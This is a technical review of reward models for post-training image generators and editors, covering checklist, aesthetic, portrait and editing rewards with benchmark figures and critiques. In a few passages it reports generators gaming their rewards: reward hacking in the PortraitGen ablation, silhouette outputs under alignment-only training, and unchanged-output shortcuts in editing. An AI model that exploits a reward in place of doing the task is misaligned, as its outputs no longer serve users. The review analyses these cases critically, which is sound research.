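Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Logits of 3 and 1 give σ(2) = 0.88. Like Qwen's weighted average, this score can separate two rollouts that would both get a plain "Yes", but it doesn't show which part of the prompt is in doubt.

### Turning the prompt into a checklist

A checklist method splits the prompt into questions before the VLM processes any image. *TIFA* (2023) was an early example. People largely agree on the answers to such questions. In one test, two of 20 graduate students answered each of 1,029 questions about 126 generated images, and agreement was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

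*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds dependencies between the questions. If the answer to "Is there a notice on the wall?" is no, then "Does the notice read RESIDENCY?" fails automatically. Without this rule, the VLM might answer yes to the second question because the word appears on a canvas. The reward is the share of questions that pass.

Suppose the artist prompt gives ten questions: whether there is a woman, whether she wears a T-shirt, whether it is white, what it says, whether she looks focused, whether there is a notice, what the notice says, whether the setting is a studio, whether the setting is textured, and whether the style is comic. Picture A fails one question and scores 0.9. Picture B fails both questions about the notice and scores 0.8. Picture C fails three and scores 0.7. The checklist ranks B above C, while Qwen's cap ranks B last. Li and colleagues warn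 that when scores are averaged, good answers elsewhere can partly make up for a critical failure.

The VLM's answers are mostly right. Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 pictures, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer 93.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, which they chose for training because it is easier to run, agreed with the person 91.9% of the time. With 18 questions per picture, Qwen3.5-27B gets about 1.5 wrong, so two rollouts that differ on a single question may be equally good.

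Which language model writes the questions seems to matter less. On a separate benchmark of 310 hard prompts, replacing the checklists from Gemini 3 Pro with ones from GPT-5.4 lowered the scores of all 11 generators by 0.05 to 0.09, but no generator moved more than one place in the ranking.

Checklists also work at scale. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses 182,230 questions for about 10,000 prompts, with up to 70 for one prompt. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the questions in advance, so only the VLM that answers them has to run during training. No person audited the questions, which the paper lists as a limitation.

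Questions about requested content don't catch unrequested additions. One prompt specified that children's toys should appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but a generator trained on a checklist and a preference reward also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The researchers therefore wrote another 26,213 questions about unwanted content, such as whether the picture is free of prominent unrequested objects. These questions count only when a language model has classified the prompt as strict, because additions to a loose prompt like "cat in red moccasins" may be welcome.

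### One question or many

*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using the same VLM, Qwen3.5-27B. The first three columns of numbers below show how closely each method's ranking of images follows human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The last column shows accuracy on a test of captions with negation, such as "no lamp".

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Negation |
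|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole prompt | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 84.7% |
| Checklist that always expects "yes" | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 19.1% |
| Checklist with DEPICT's agreement rule | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 88.3% |
| Agreement rule plus the single question | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 86.9% |

The ordinary checklist beats the single question on only one of the three sets of ratings. It does worse than chance on negation because it always counts "yes" as the right answer. A prompt for a desk with no lamp may produce the question "Is there a lamp?", and the correct picture then loses points.

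DEPICT asks the VLM each question twice, once about the picture and once about the prompt alone, and uses the probability that the two answers agree as the score. If "yes" has a probability of 0.05 both times, the score is 0.05·0.05 + 0.95·0.95 = 0.905, instead of 0.05. Wording the questions so that "yes" always means the picture complies, as in the questions about unwanted content described above, can also avoid the problem.

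Combining the checklist with the single question gives the highest correlation on all three sets, but only the gain on GenAI-Bench is clearly larger than chance variation.

These figures measure agreement with people, not usefulness in training. Li and colleagues compared a checklist with direct scoring as rewards for training a generator that places people and objects from several reference pictures in a new scene. Their checklist reward averages about eight "yes" probabilities from a 4-billion-parameter VLM they trained for the task. The direct scores for instruction-following and likeness of the subjects came from a 27-billion-parameter VLM without this training.

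GPT-5.4 then rated the results out of 100. The original generator got 41.78, the one trained on the checklist got 52.50, and the one trained on direct scores got 51.84. With one run each, the last two are effectively tied. The checklist's scores also didn't agree with human rankings significantly better than the direct scores did. The checklist's practical advantage is that a much smaller model could do the scoring.

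### FIRM-Gen: learning from a larger model's checklists

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, use written checklists only to produce training data for a reward model, FIRM-Gen-8B. The process has four steps:

1. Five generators, from the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the much newer Z-Image-Turbo, make pictures from prompts in public collections. The range is meant to keep the reward model from learning the flaws of one generator.
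2. Qwen3-32B, a language model that sees only the prompt, writes a checklist covering subjects, attributes, actions, style and composition, and anything the prompt forbids.
3. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large VLM, receives the picture, the prompt and the checklist. It assesses each point in writing and then gives a score from 1 to 5.
4. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller VLM, trains on the resulting 292,792 examples and becomes FIRM-Gen-8B.

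A score of 5 means everything is correct, and a 4 means one or two minor details are off. A 3 means the main subject is there but several requirements are missing. If most of the main subjects are missing or wrong, the score is 2, which has much the same effect as Qwen's cap. A 1 means the picture has nothing to do with the prompt.

In use, FIRM-Gen-8B gets only the prompt and the image and has to work out the requirements itself, so it may check two rollouts against different requirements, as with TRM. Its training scores come entirely from the larger VLM, so it can learn that model's mistakes.

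To test the model, Zhao and colleagues had human experts score 250 other pictures from 1 to 5. The table gives the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the human one, so lower is better. The hard pictures come from more complex prompts.

| Model | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| FIRM-Gen-8B | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
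| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

If all scores are whole numbers, an error of 0.51 could mean that the model is one point off on about half the pictures and exactly right on the rest. For comparison, scoring every picture a 4 would give an error of 1.04. FIRM-Gen-8B's lead over GPT-5 is negligible, since a one-point change on two or three pictures would erase it.

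Training reduced the error by 0.18 on easy prompts but only 0.06 on hard ones. This is a little surprising, because checklists are supposed to help most with complex prompts. Even without a checklist, the large VLM that produced the training scores is still more accurate than FIRM-Gen-8B on the hard prompts.

GRPO uses only relative scores, so scoring every image half a point too high would do no harm, but errors that vary from image to image can reverse the order of two similar rollouts. The average error doesn't distinguish between these cases.

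Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved only slightly more when trained with FIRM-Gen-8B as the reward than with the untrained 8B model, a general-purpose VLM that had no reward training. Its score on the long prompts of UniGenBench++ rose from 64.67 to 76.22 with FIRM-Gen-8B and to 74.50 with the untrained model. Its GenEval score rose from 0.52 to 0.77 with FIRM-Gen-8B and to 0.76 with the untrained model.

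### Reading the lettering

Text in an image can be checked more exactly, because the prompt often gives the words that should appear. A text-recognition program reads the image, and its output is compared with those words. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Swift-Image, a generator trained with a recognition model called PP-OCRv6 in addition to a VLM-based alignment score, to get the words right and reduce malformed letters.

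The report doesn't give a formula for this reward, but *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives one for a similar reward. Its researchers added the reward because training could badly damage Ideogram 4's lettering. A VLM first transcribes all the text in the picture without seeing the prompt, so the expected words can't influence its reading. Each requested phrase then scores

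0.5·exact + 0.3·partial + 0.2·recall

where "exact" is 1 if the phrase appears letter for letter and 0 otherwise, "partial" measures how similar the letters are, and "recall" is the share of its words that appear anywhere.

If the artist's shirt reads "ART IS FRE", exact is 0, partial is about 0.95 and recall is 2/3, for a score of 0.42. If the notice is correct, it scores 1, and the image gets the average of the two scores, 0.71. An all-or-nothing check would give the shirt 0, the same as a blank shirt, so the generator would learn nothing from getting close.

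The formula doesn't check where the words appear, so "ART IS FREE" on the wall would count as fully correct. It also doesn't penalize extra text, and it doesn't apply to prompts with no text to render.

### Good matches that are bad pictures

A picture can contain everything in the prompt and still be badly drawn. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same prompt, with one picture clean and the other visibly flawed. A reward based on Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, scored the clean one higher in 46, and scored the flawed one higher in 13. Results were similar for a VLM fine-tuned to judge the match with the prompt, which tied in 149 pairs, scored the clean picture higher in 39, and scored the flawed one higher in 14.

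A reward that checks only whether the requested objects are present can correctly give the same score to a sound image and one with a duplicated limb or a warped tennis racket. Training on that reward therefore doesn't discourage such defects, so developers check structure separately. Hu and colleagues score anatomy, intact objects and well-formed lettering under visual quality, and the Qwen team uses its portrait reward to check finger counts.

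The two rewards in Hong and colleagues' test could also give conflicting scores for whether an image matched its prompt. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", both pictures scored a perfect 1.0 from the detector and 0 from the VLM.

Public votes show a similar gap between matching the prompt and being liked. Among the 11 commercial generators that Ban and colleagues tested, recraft-v4 came fourth at following hard prompts but ranked 29th on the public Arena leaderboard.

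Training on alignment alone can therefore make pictures worse overall. When *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* trained FLUX.2 [dev] only on its checklist, the resulting model won 36.6% of comparisons with the original, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Sample pictures had washed-out detail, and some had even lost the style or scenery that the prompt requested. When Zhao and colleagues trained a generator on instruction-following alone, it tended to respond to short prompts that only named an object with a black silhouette of that object.

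## Scoring aesthetic quality and portraits

A black silhouette can satisfy a prompt that only names an object, so developers pair the alignment reward with a second reward for how good the picture looks. They can use a checklist to verify that a picture has three apples, but aesthetic quality is harder to define because people disagree about beauty, and some users want a picture that most people would find ugly.

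### Qwen's aesthetic reward

In the Qwen report, Xu and colleagues describe their rewards for new pictures as layers. The alignment reward comes first, the aesthetic reward adds texture and composition, and the portrait reward sets extra standards for pictures of people.

The aesthetic reward is a VLM trained on the quality and fidelity ratings described earlier. Having two ratings distinguishes pictures with different flaws. A landscape with golden light and convincing bark might get 5 for quality but 2 for fidelity because a branch passes through a rock. A correctly drawn landscape with murky colours and flat light might get 2 for quality and 5 for fidelity. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they combine the two ratings into one score, but a simple average would hide this difference by giving both landscapes 3.5.

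The ratings also don't quite match the reward's purpose. Xu and colleagues want the reward to emphasise balanced composition, realistic light, texture and artistic coherence, but their listed criteria for raters don't include composition. The prompts for the rated pictures came from portrait photographs, while the reward also has to score landscapes and posters. Their sample pictures of a hillside and a lighthouse suggest that what is learned from portraits carries over to other subjects to some extent.

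### VisionReward's small questions

VisionReward replaces broad ratings with 61 yes-or-no questions. The researchers divided human preference into five dimensions (alignment, composition, quality, fidelity and safety), then into 18 sub-dimensions. They gave each sub-dimension a graded scale and turned each scale into questions.

In the VisionReward paper, Xu and colleagues report about 3 million answers for 48,000 images. They trained the annotators and gave them more than ten examples for each kind of judgement. The annotators agreed on 89.3% of answers. High agreement means less if most answers are the same, since two people who each said "yes" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82%.

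The weights come from about 44,000 human choices, through the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w_1·(a_1 − b_1) + … + w_61·(a_61 − b_61))

Here a_1 is 1 if picture A gets a "yes" on question 1 and 0 otherwise, and b_1 is defined the same way for picture B. Suppose only three questions matter, with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Picture A gets a "yes" on the first and third, and picture B gets a "yes" only on the second. The difference is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the predicted chance that people prefer A is 65%.

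VisionReward breaks taste into questions and loses little accuracy by doing so. It is right on 81.7% of the pairs in HPSv2's test set, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2. On the 500 SDXL pairs, it scores 59.5% and PickScore scores 57.6%, a difference of about ten pairs.

The separate answers also help in choosing training data. Xu and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on fixed pairs of better and worse samples instead of on scored rollouts. They kept a pair only if the better sample scored at least as high on every dimension. For a video generator, selecting pairs by total score lowered the alignment score from 1.733 to 1.697, while the stricter rule raised it to 1.766. Because VisionReward both chose the pairs and scored the results, the test shows that the rule helps maintain quality on the dimensions VisionReward measures, but doesn't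 show whether viewers noticed a difference.

The weights are the same for every prompt, so if a "yes" to a question about brightness raises the score of a beach scene, it also raises the score of a funeral scene.

### When extra detail lowers the score

Reward models built on CLIP or BLIP can also score a picture lower for containing more than its prompt mentions. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model add style and detail to 800 short prompts without changing their subjects. Six generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1-dev, made pictures from both versions of each prompt.

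Pictures from the detailed prompts had lower average scores from all five scorers (CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore) for all six generators. ImageReward's average for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.188 to −0.078, but some drops were tiny, such as HPSv2's from 0.279 to 0.278 for FLUX.1-dev. A predictor of aesthetic ratings that ignores the prompt gave these pictures a higher average for all six generators.

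Ba and colleagues explain this with an approximation:

CLIP score ≈ shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the picture)

Suppose the prompt holds 4 units of information and two pictures each contain all 4. A plain picture with 9 units in total scores 4/√(4 × 9) = 0.67. A richer one with 16 units scores 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.50, although it leaves out nothing in the prompt. This is only a rough model of CLIP, which compares two lists of numbers and never computes these quantities.

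The experiment doesn't show that people preferred the detailed pictures, because nobody voted on them. The aesthetic predictor is a weak substitute for human votes. In a later experiment, it gave its highest score to a generator trained on PickScore, even though Ba and colleagues considered the colours and style of that generator's images badly distorted. Some of the lower scores may also have been deserved. Experts checked 1,000 training items that the researchers had made in a similar way, and found that 5% of the images failed to meet the requirements.

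### The ICT and HP scores

Ba and colleagues propose two scores instead. The Image-Contained-Text (ICT) score measures how much of the prompt appears in the picture and has a ceiling, so extra detail in the picture does not lower it. The High-Preference (HP) score uses the picture alone.

Both models start from CLIP and learn from 360,000 sets of three pictures. The first two come from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of user choices, and consist of a rejected picture and the one the user preferred. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made the third from a refined prompt. For ICT, the third picture always has a target score of 1. The target for the preferred picture is

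min(CLIP similarity / θ, 1)

where θ is the similarity that counts as a full match. The rejected picture's target follows the same formula but cannot exceed the preferred picture's. For HP, the model learns to rank the third picture above the preferred one and the preferred one above the rejected one. Its loss for each pair is

max(0, 0.2 − (better picture's score − worse picture's score))

which reaches zero once the better picture leads by 0.2. The combined reward multiplies ICT by HP. A beautiful picture that ignores its prompt might score 0.1 on ICT and 0.9 on HP, for a reward of only 0.09.

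The table gives the percentage of pairs that each scorer ranks in the intended order.

| Scorer | Preferred above rejected | Refined above preferred |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| ICT | 64.7 | 100 |
| HP | 65.0 | 100 |
| ICT × HP | 66.4 | 100 |

Ba and colleagues report an average gain of nearly 10 points over PickScore, but all of it comes from comparisons with the third picture. The researchers decided in advance that this picture was best, and the perfect accuracy on these comparisons may mean only that the models recognise the look of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. On the pairs that people judged, the combined score is 8 points less accurate than PickScore.

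The evidence from training a generator is better, because people judged the results. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo by sending gradients through the reward, as in DRaFT. Ten annotators then compared pictures for 300 prompts. The generator trained on HP won 70.9% of comparisons with the original, the one trained on the combined score 67.3%, and the one trained on ICT alone 56.2%. The generator trained on the combined score also won 71.4% of comparisons with one trained on PickScore.

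Most of the gain therefore came from HP, the score that ignores the prompt. Part of the gain may be imitation, since Turbo is a faster version of the generator that made the "best" training pictures. HP also can't account for a user wanting something plain or rough, so the combined score has to rely on ICT for that.

### The case against one standard of beauty

A general preference for rich, clean pictures suits most requests. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this preference becomes a problem when it overrides what a user explicitly asks for. They are concerned with deliberate departures from convention, such as clashing colours, blur, surreal proportions or grief, not with accidental errors.

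They first argue that a population has a statistical average taste, but the person typing the prompt may not share it. The way ratings are collected narrows this average further. For HPSv3, for example, almost 89% of annotators were between 18 and 40, and annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify. Its developers trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. Such filters remove noise, but they also remove the pictures people disagree about, where unconventional taste would appear.

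Guo and colleagues also describe a feedback effect they call "reversed alignment". People who keep getting polished pictures may come to accept the polish as correct, so that the generator changes its users' taste. The paper also borrows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple number, such as a step count or a grade average, can replace the richer value it was meant to track. Both claims concern long-term effects on people, which the paper's experiments don't measure.

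The experiments test whether reward models and generators follow unusual requests. Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary captions and had a VLM rewrite each one to ask for two to four traits that VisionReward's guidelines describe as bad. Ten generators each made one picture from every caption and one from its rewrite. The reward models then chose which of the two pictures better fitted the rewritten prompt. A large VLM supplied the correct answers and agreed strongly with human raters (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

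In one example, the prompt asked for a picture with poor lighting, visual noise and no background detail. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched this description and 11.56 to a clean picture made without those instructions.

A second test isolated emotion by using an editing model to make happy faces angry, fearful or sad. The edits were meant to leave everything else unchanged. The reward models had to choose the face that matched a prompt describing the negative emotion. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in both tests.

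| Scorer | Unconventional prompts | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 96.5 | 96 | 79 | 95 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 | 55 | 49 | 77 |
| HPSv2 (version 2.1 in the first test) | 56.5 | 70 | 64 | 88 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 | 19 | 32 | 44 |

BLIP's results show that a fairly small model can detect the requested traits, so HPSv3's failures come mainly from what it learned to reward. The effect varies between models, and PickScore is right on 85.1% of the unconventional prompts, not far below the 91.3% of a CLIP model without preference training. The published scores imply that the unconventional picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a model could achieve high accuracy by favoring rough pictures as well as by following the prompt.

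Real photographs gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure and other unusual traits. For each photograph, a generator made a clean picture from a caption that described the content but not the style. HPSv3 scored both images against the full caption, which described the style too, and rated the clean picture 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

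They also scored about 10,000 paintings, which averaged 5.86. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23. The average would have ranked tenth of 12 on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard, below most modern generators. This comparison is less direct than the one with photographs, because the paintings and the leaderboard entries had different prompts.

Generators trained on such rewards can develop the same tendency. Guo and colleagues tested a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. About 64% of the time, its picture for the rewritten prompt was no closer to the request than its picture for the ordinary caption. It rendered happy faces well but often gave faces meant to show anger, fear or sadness neutral or even cheerful expressions. The original FLUX.1-dev rendered all four emotions about equally well.

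But a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore was not significantly less likely than the original to carry out the requests, though its pictures for the rewritten prompts looked more conventional, judging by HPSv3's scores.

The best argument for favoring attractive images by default is that any default has to suit someone's taste, and most people who type a short prompt want an attractive picture. A reward model that lowers the score for blur will therefore usually be right. Guo and colleagues accept that general preferences can set the default, as long as an explicit request overrides it. They reject the objection that the requested traits are just technical faults. They think low clarity is the only trait they used that might count as a fault, and photographers use even that on purpose.

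Their results also suggest that the two goals are compatible. Google's Nano Banana showed the largest difference between its ordinary and unconventional pictures, and it was still good at conventional ones. FLUX.1 Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste instead of a general average, followed the unusual prompts best among the FLUX models. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, namely that aesthetic rewards do harm when they outweigh the prompt, and that how often this happens depends on the reward model and the generator's training.

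Qwen's reward could have the same problem. Its fidelity rating favours correct structure and physical consistency, which images for surreal prompts are meant to violate, and its alignment checks don't list style or mood. Xu and colleagues don't test prompts of this kind.

### How Krea 2 keeps its styles apart

The company behind FLUX.1 Krea later built a generator from scratch with variety as a main goal. In *Krea 2 Technical Report* (June 2026), Lee, Millon and colleagues write that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default looks.

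Lee and colleagues take their first measure before any reward training, when they select pre-training images. Developers often filter these images with an aesthetic score, but such scores can treat deliberate motion blur as a defect. Lee and colleagues use the scores only to remove extremely poor images, not to show the generator high-scoring images more often. They deliberately keep some unattractive images because, if the caption describes the flaw accurately, the generator learns what the flaw is and can later avoid it. They also exclude AI-generated images because they found that even a small share biased the results.

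Krea 2 is trained with reinforcement learning, mainly using a general aesthetic reward. Three other rewards cover prompt-following, text rendering and structural faults. The aesthetic reward model learned from choices between pairs of pictures using the Bradley–Terry model, an approach the Qwen team rejected in favour of ratings. Lee and colleagues compared this reward model with a VLM that judges two pictures at once, and chose the Bradley–Terry version as the best balance of quality and speed.

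The explicit reward for variety applies to a different part of the system, the prompt expander. This language model turns a user's short prompt into a detailed description for the generator. Lee and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning on the quality of the resulting pictures, and they found that it can learn to add the same safe, high-scoring style to everything. To counter this, they use the vision network DINOv3 to turn each picture in a group into a list of numbers, and they give a higher reward when the lists differ more.

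When Krea gradually reduced the weight of this reward, the pictures quickly became less varied, so it kept the reward active throughout training. It gives no figures for the effect. Variety helps users who haven't specified a style, whereas Guo and colleagues describe users who ask for an ugly picture and need the generator to comply. For those requests, Krea 2 relies on its prompt-following reward and on a feature that copies the style of reference images. Krea has since released a report on a successor, Krea 3.

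### Why portraits get their own reward

Viewers notice small errors in a face or hand that they would miss in a bush. For the Qwen system, Xu and colleagues found that general aesthetic training was not enough for pictures of people, so they trained a separate VLM on portraits. It checks for the wrong number of fingers, distorted facial features and unnatural body proportions, and it rewards realistic skin and hair.

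It also rewards good looks. The instructions to raters focus on facial attractiveness as well as the realism of skin and hair, and Xu and colleagues write that they capture "the standards of human beauty". They don't say who the raters were or how much the raters agreed with each other. A later section covers whether such scores favour certain ages, skin tones or features.

Even if the raters are fair, a single score for faults and attractiveness may let a beautiful face make up for a sixth finger, or favor a younger, smoother man when the prompt asks for an exhausted old fisherman. Krea 2 keeps faults and attractiveness apart. Lee and colleagues trained their separate fault detector because they found that training on aesthetics and prompt-following alone could produce extra fingers and malformed limbs, which general-purpose VLM judges often missed. Neither team reports how accurately its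 model detects faults.

### PortraitGen's two rewards

*PortraitGen* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) aims for realism more than beauty. It is designed to remove the oily skin, distorted hands and artificial sheen that FLUX.1-dev often produces. A separate system, RealGen, tackles this problem using detectors of synthetic images as its reward.

OmniReward, the first of PortraitGen's reward models, scores one picture at a time. Professional annotators gave each picture 0, 1 or 2 for content, clarity, colour and lighting, and composition. They had to justify every 0, and visible AI artefacts meant a 0 for content. A VLM expanded their notes into written reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter VLM then learned to write the reasoning, followed by the scores, from more than 90,000 of these examples.

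On 1,000 test pictures, OmniReward matched the human score 90.7% of the time on average, ranging from 85.7% for composition to 95.8% for colour. The same VLM without this training matched only 6.7% of the time. This is suspiciously low, because random guessing among three scores would match about a third of the time. The VLM may have scored poorly more because it used the scale incorrectly than because it couldn't judge pictures.

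The second model, AI-Portrait, compares two pictures and picks the one that looks more artificial or has oilier skin. Li and colleagues took about 10,000 real photographs and had FLUX.1-dev, Z-Image and Qwen-Image each generate a counterpart from each photograph's caption. This gave 30,000 pairs, in which the generated picture is always labeled as the more artificial one. They left out written reasons for the labels because some generated pictures have no visible flaw, and a VLM asked to explain the label would invent one.

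AI-Portrait was right on 96.2% of test pairs for artificial appearance and 96.5% for oiliness, against about 51% for the untrained model. But people didn't rate oiliness in these pairs, and the generated picture was treated as the correct answer to both questions. The results therefore show that the model can tell photographs from generated pictures, but not that it can assess skin or rank two generated pictures, which is most of what it has to do during training.

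### Real photographs in the training group

An ordinary GRPO group contains only the generator's own pictures, so if they all have waxy skin, even the best one does. Li and colleagues therefore add a real photograph to each group, alongside 11 pictures the generator made from the photograph's caption.

GRPO needs the probability of each generation step, which a photograph doesn't have. Li and colleagues obtain these probabilities by inversion, which runs the generator backwards from the photograph to the noise that would have produced it. They then run the generator forwards from that noise and record the probability of each step.

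OmniReward scores all 12 pictures, and AI-Portrait compares every pair to give each picture a win rate, as in Pref-GRPO. If the photograph comes first in a clear ranking, its advantage from the win rates is +1.59, so the update makes the generator more likely to follow the steps that lead to the photograph. In effect, this mixes some ordinary training on good photographs into reinforcement learning.

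Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on FLUX.1-dev with prompts for 1,000 portraits. The figures are average OmniReward content scores, out of 2.

| Training | Content score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| Both new rewards, no photographs | 0.51 |
| Photographs, with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards | 0.61 |
| Both new rewards and photographs | 0.97 |

Without photographs, the new rewards lowered the content score, even though that score was part of the reward. Li and colleagues think the pictures were so similar that they all got the same scores, and that reward hacking followed. This explanation is incomplete, because hacking would normally raise a score used in training. The other reward may have favored changes that lowered the content score.

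The final score of 0.97 equals that of Qwen-Image, which had none of this training. Scores from other reward models barely changed, with PickScore, for example, rising from 22.66 to 22.77. In a small study, five undergraduates compared 100 pairs of pictures. They preferred PortraitGen for realism, aesthetics and match with the prompt, both over FLUX.1-dev and over a version trained with an earlier GRPO method. The study supports the finding of an improvement, but five students are too few to establish its size.

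### BeautyGRPO's preferences for retouching

A retouching model edits a photograph of a real person, so it should remove acne but keep moles, pores and the person's features. For *BeautyGRPO*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 pairs of retouched portraits to train a reward model to judge this balance. Three editing models, including Nano Banana, produced the candidate retouches, and some pairs compare one of these with a reference retouch.

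The labels cover skin smoothing, blemish removal, texture, clarity and preservation of identity. Three large VLMs first scored each pair, then trained annotators checked the scores and senior experts settled disagreements. This is cheaper than having people judge from scratch, but annotators who see the VLMs' scores first may tend to accept them.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM on these pairs in three stages. The model first learned to imitate written reasoning for 2,000 of them. It then wrote its own reasoning for the other 8,000, and the researchers trained it further on the attempts that reached the correct choice through a coherent argument. In the final stage, they used GRPO to train it on the pairs where it had been inconsistent.

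The reward model then served to train FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model. Flow-GRPO's random noise caused trouble here, because it left visible grain on faces that should have stayed almost unchanged. BeautyGRPO pulls some of the steps towards a retouched example that people liked:

next state = (1 − λ)·(ordinary random step) + λ·(step straight towards the example)

The pull λ is strong at first, while the structure of the face forms, and weakens later so that the generator can produce different fine textures. Like PortraitGen, the method guides training with a good picture from outside the group, but it uses the picture only to steer sampling and gives it no reward.

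On 1,000 test portraits, the average score from NIMA, a learned predictor of aesthetic ratings, was 4.69 before reinforcement learning. It fell to 4.57 with plain Flow-GRPO and rose to 5.12 with BeautyGRPO. The specialised reward contributed to this gain, since the average reached only 4.74 to 4.76 when three general-purpose reward models for editing replaced it.

Human voters also preferred BeautyGRPO. Yang and colleagues showed 100 people 20 portraits, each with five retouched versions, and asked for their favourite. BeautyGRPO's version got 63.3% of the votes. The same editing model before reinforcement learning came second with 12.0%, and Nano Banana got 9.8%. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large margin, though 20 portraits are a narrow sample.

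The improvement came with a small loss of likeness. The average similarity between the original and retouched faces, measured with a face-recognition network, fell from 0.973 to 0.952. Yang and colleagues regard some loss as unavoidable when retouching changes texture and structure. Likeness fell even though identity is one of the reward model's five dimensions.

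## Scoring whether an edit was carried out and the rest left alone

BeautyGRPO improved its portraits but slightly reduced their likeness, and every image editor faces a similar trade-off between making the requested change and leaving the rest alone. A reward model for editing therefore has to compare the result with the source picture to determine what changed, and with the instruction to determine whether the changes match what the user asked for.

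Suppose the source shows a woman in a blue coat outside a shop, and the instruction is "make the coat red". Result A has a red coat and no other change. Result B is identical to the source. Result C has a red coat, but the shop sign has new lettering and the woman has different shoes. Execution measures how fully the editor made the requested change, and consistency measures how well it preserved everything that should have stayed the same. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scores might be:

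| Result | Execution | Consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The average gives B and C similar scores, although they have opposite faults. It also gives a fairly good score to an editor that returns its input unchanged, a shortcut that matters when developers combine rewards.

Pixel similarity is a poor measure of consistency. Turning day into night should darken the whole picture, but the same darkening is a fault if the user asked only for a red coat. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rejects older similarity measures such as LPIPS because they don't take the instruction into account.

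### Qwen's instruction-following reward

In the Qwen system, a fine-tuned VLM splits the instruction into core and secondary requirements. It then checks whether the result meets each set and whether the whole picture is coherent. One of the report's sample instructions asks for a studio portrait of the man in the source picture, wearing a charcoal-grey shirt, a silver chain, a black belt and a silver watch. The core requirement might be a new portrait of the same man, and the chain, belt and watch might be secondary. Xu and colleagues don't publish an example of such a split, the weight of each part, or how well the reward agrees with human judgments.

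None of these checks directly covers unrequested changes. Result C above carries out the instruction and could be perfectly coherent. Xu and colleagues mention a "VLM-based visual consistency reward" that measures how well an edit preserves the overall structure, but they don't specify its training data, criteria or scale in the main text. Their list of rewards for the editing model has only instruction-following and a separate face-matching score, so the consistency check may be part of the instruction-following model. They added face matching because the VLM missed subtle changes to faces.

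### EditReward: learning from people's ratings

Wu and colleagues built EditReward from human ratings. They collected 9,557 pairs of a source picture and an instruction, and had six editing models generate 12 results for each pair. Annotators rated seven of the 12, chosen at random, on instruction-following and visual quality, each from 1 to 4. Agreement between annotators was 0.67 for instruction-following and 0.60 for visual quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The ratings produced about 200,000 pairs in which one edit was rated better than the other.

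The model is a VLM with a small added network that outputs a mean and a spread for each of the two dimensions. The spread represents uncertainty, so the predicted preference for a confusing pair is closer to 50%. Training averages the means across the two dimensions and raises the probability of the choice that the ratings imply.

Some pairs tie overall because one edit follows the instruction better and the other looks better. Wu and colleagues include each of these pairs twice, once with each edit as the winner. They argue that this teaches the model about trade-offs. But the two labels push a single combined score in opposite directions, so the loss is lowest when both edits score the same, and the model probably learns mainly that the edits are equally good.

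The paper also provides evidence on Qwen's preference for pointwise training, which Xu and colleagues carried over from new pictures to edits without reporting a separate comparison. Wu and colleagues compared training on ratings directly with training on pairs derived from the same ratings. On the edited images in GenAI-Bench, the version trained on pairs was right 64.0% of the time, compared with 49.6% for the version trained on ratings. Random guessing would be right 25.9% of the time because the test includes ties. The version trained on pairs also matched human ratings of single edits more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.36 against 0.13.

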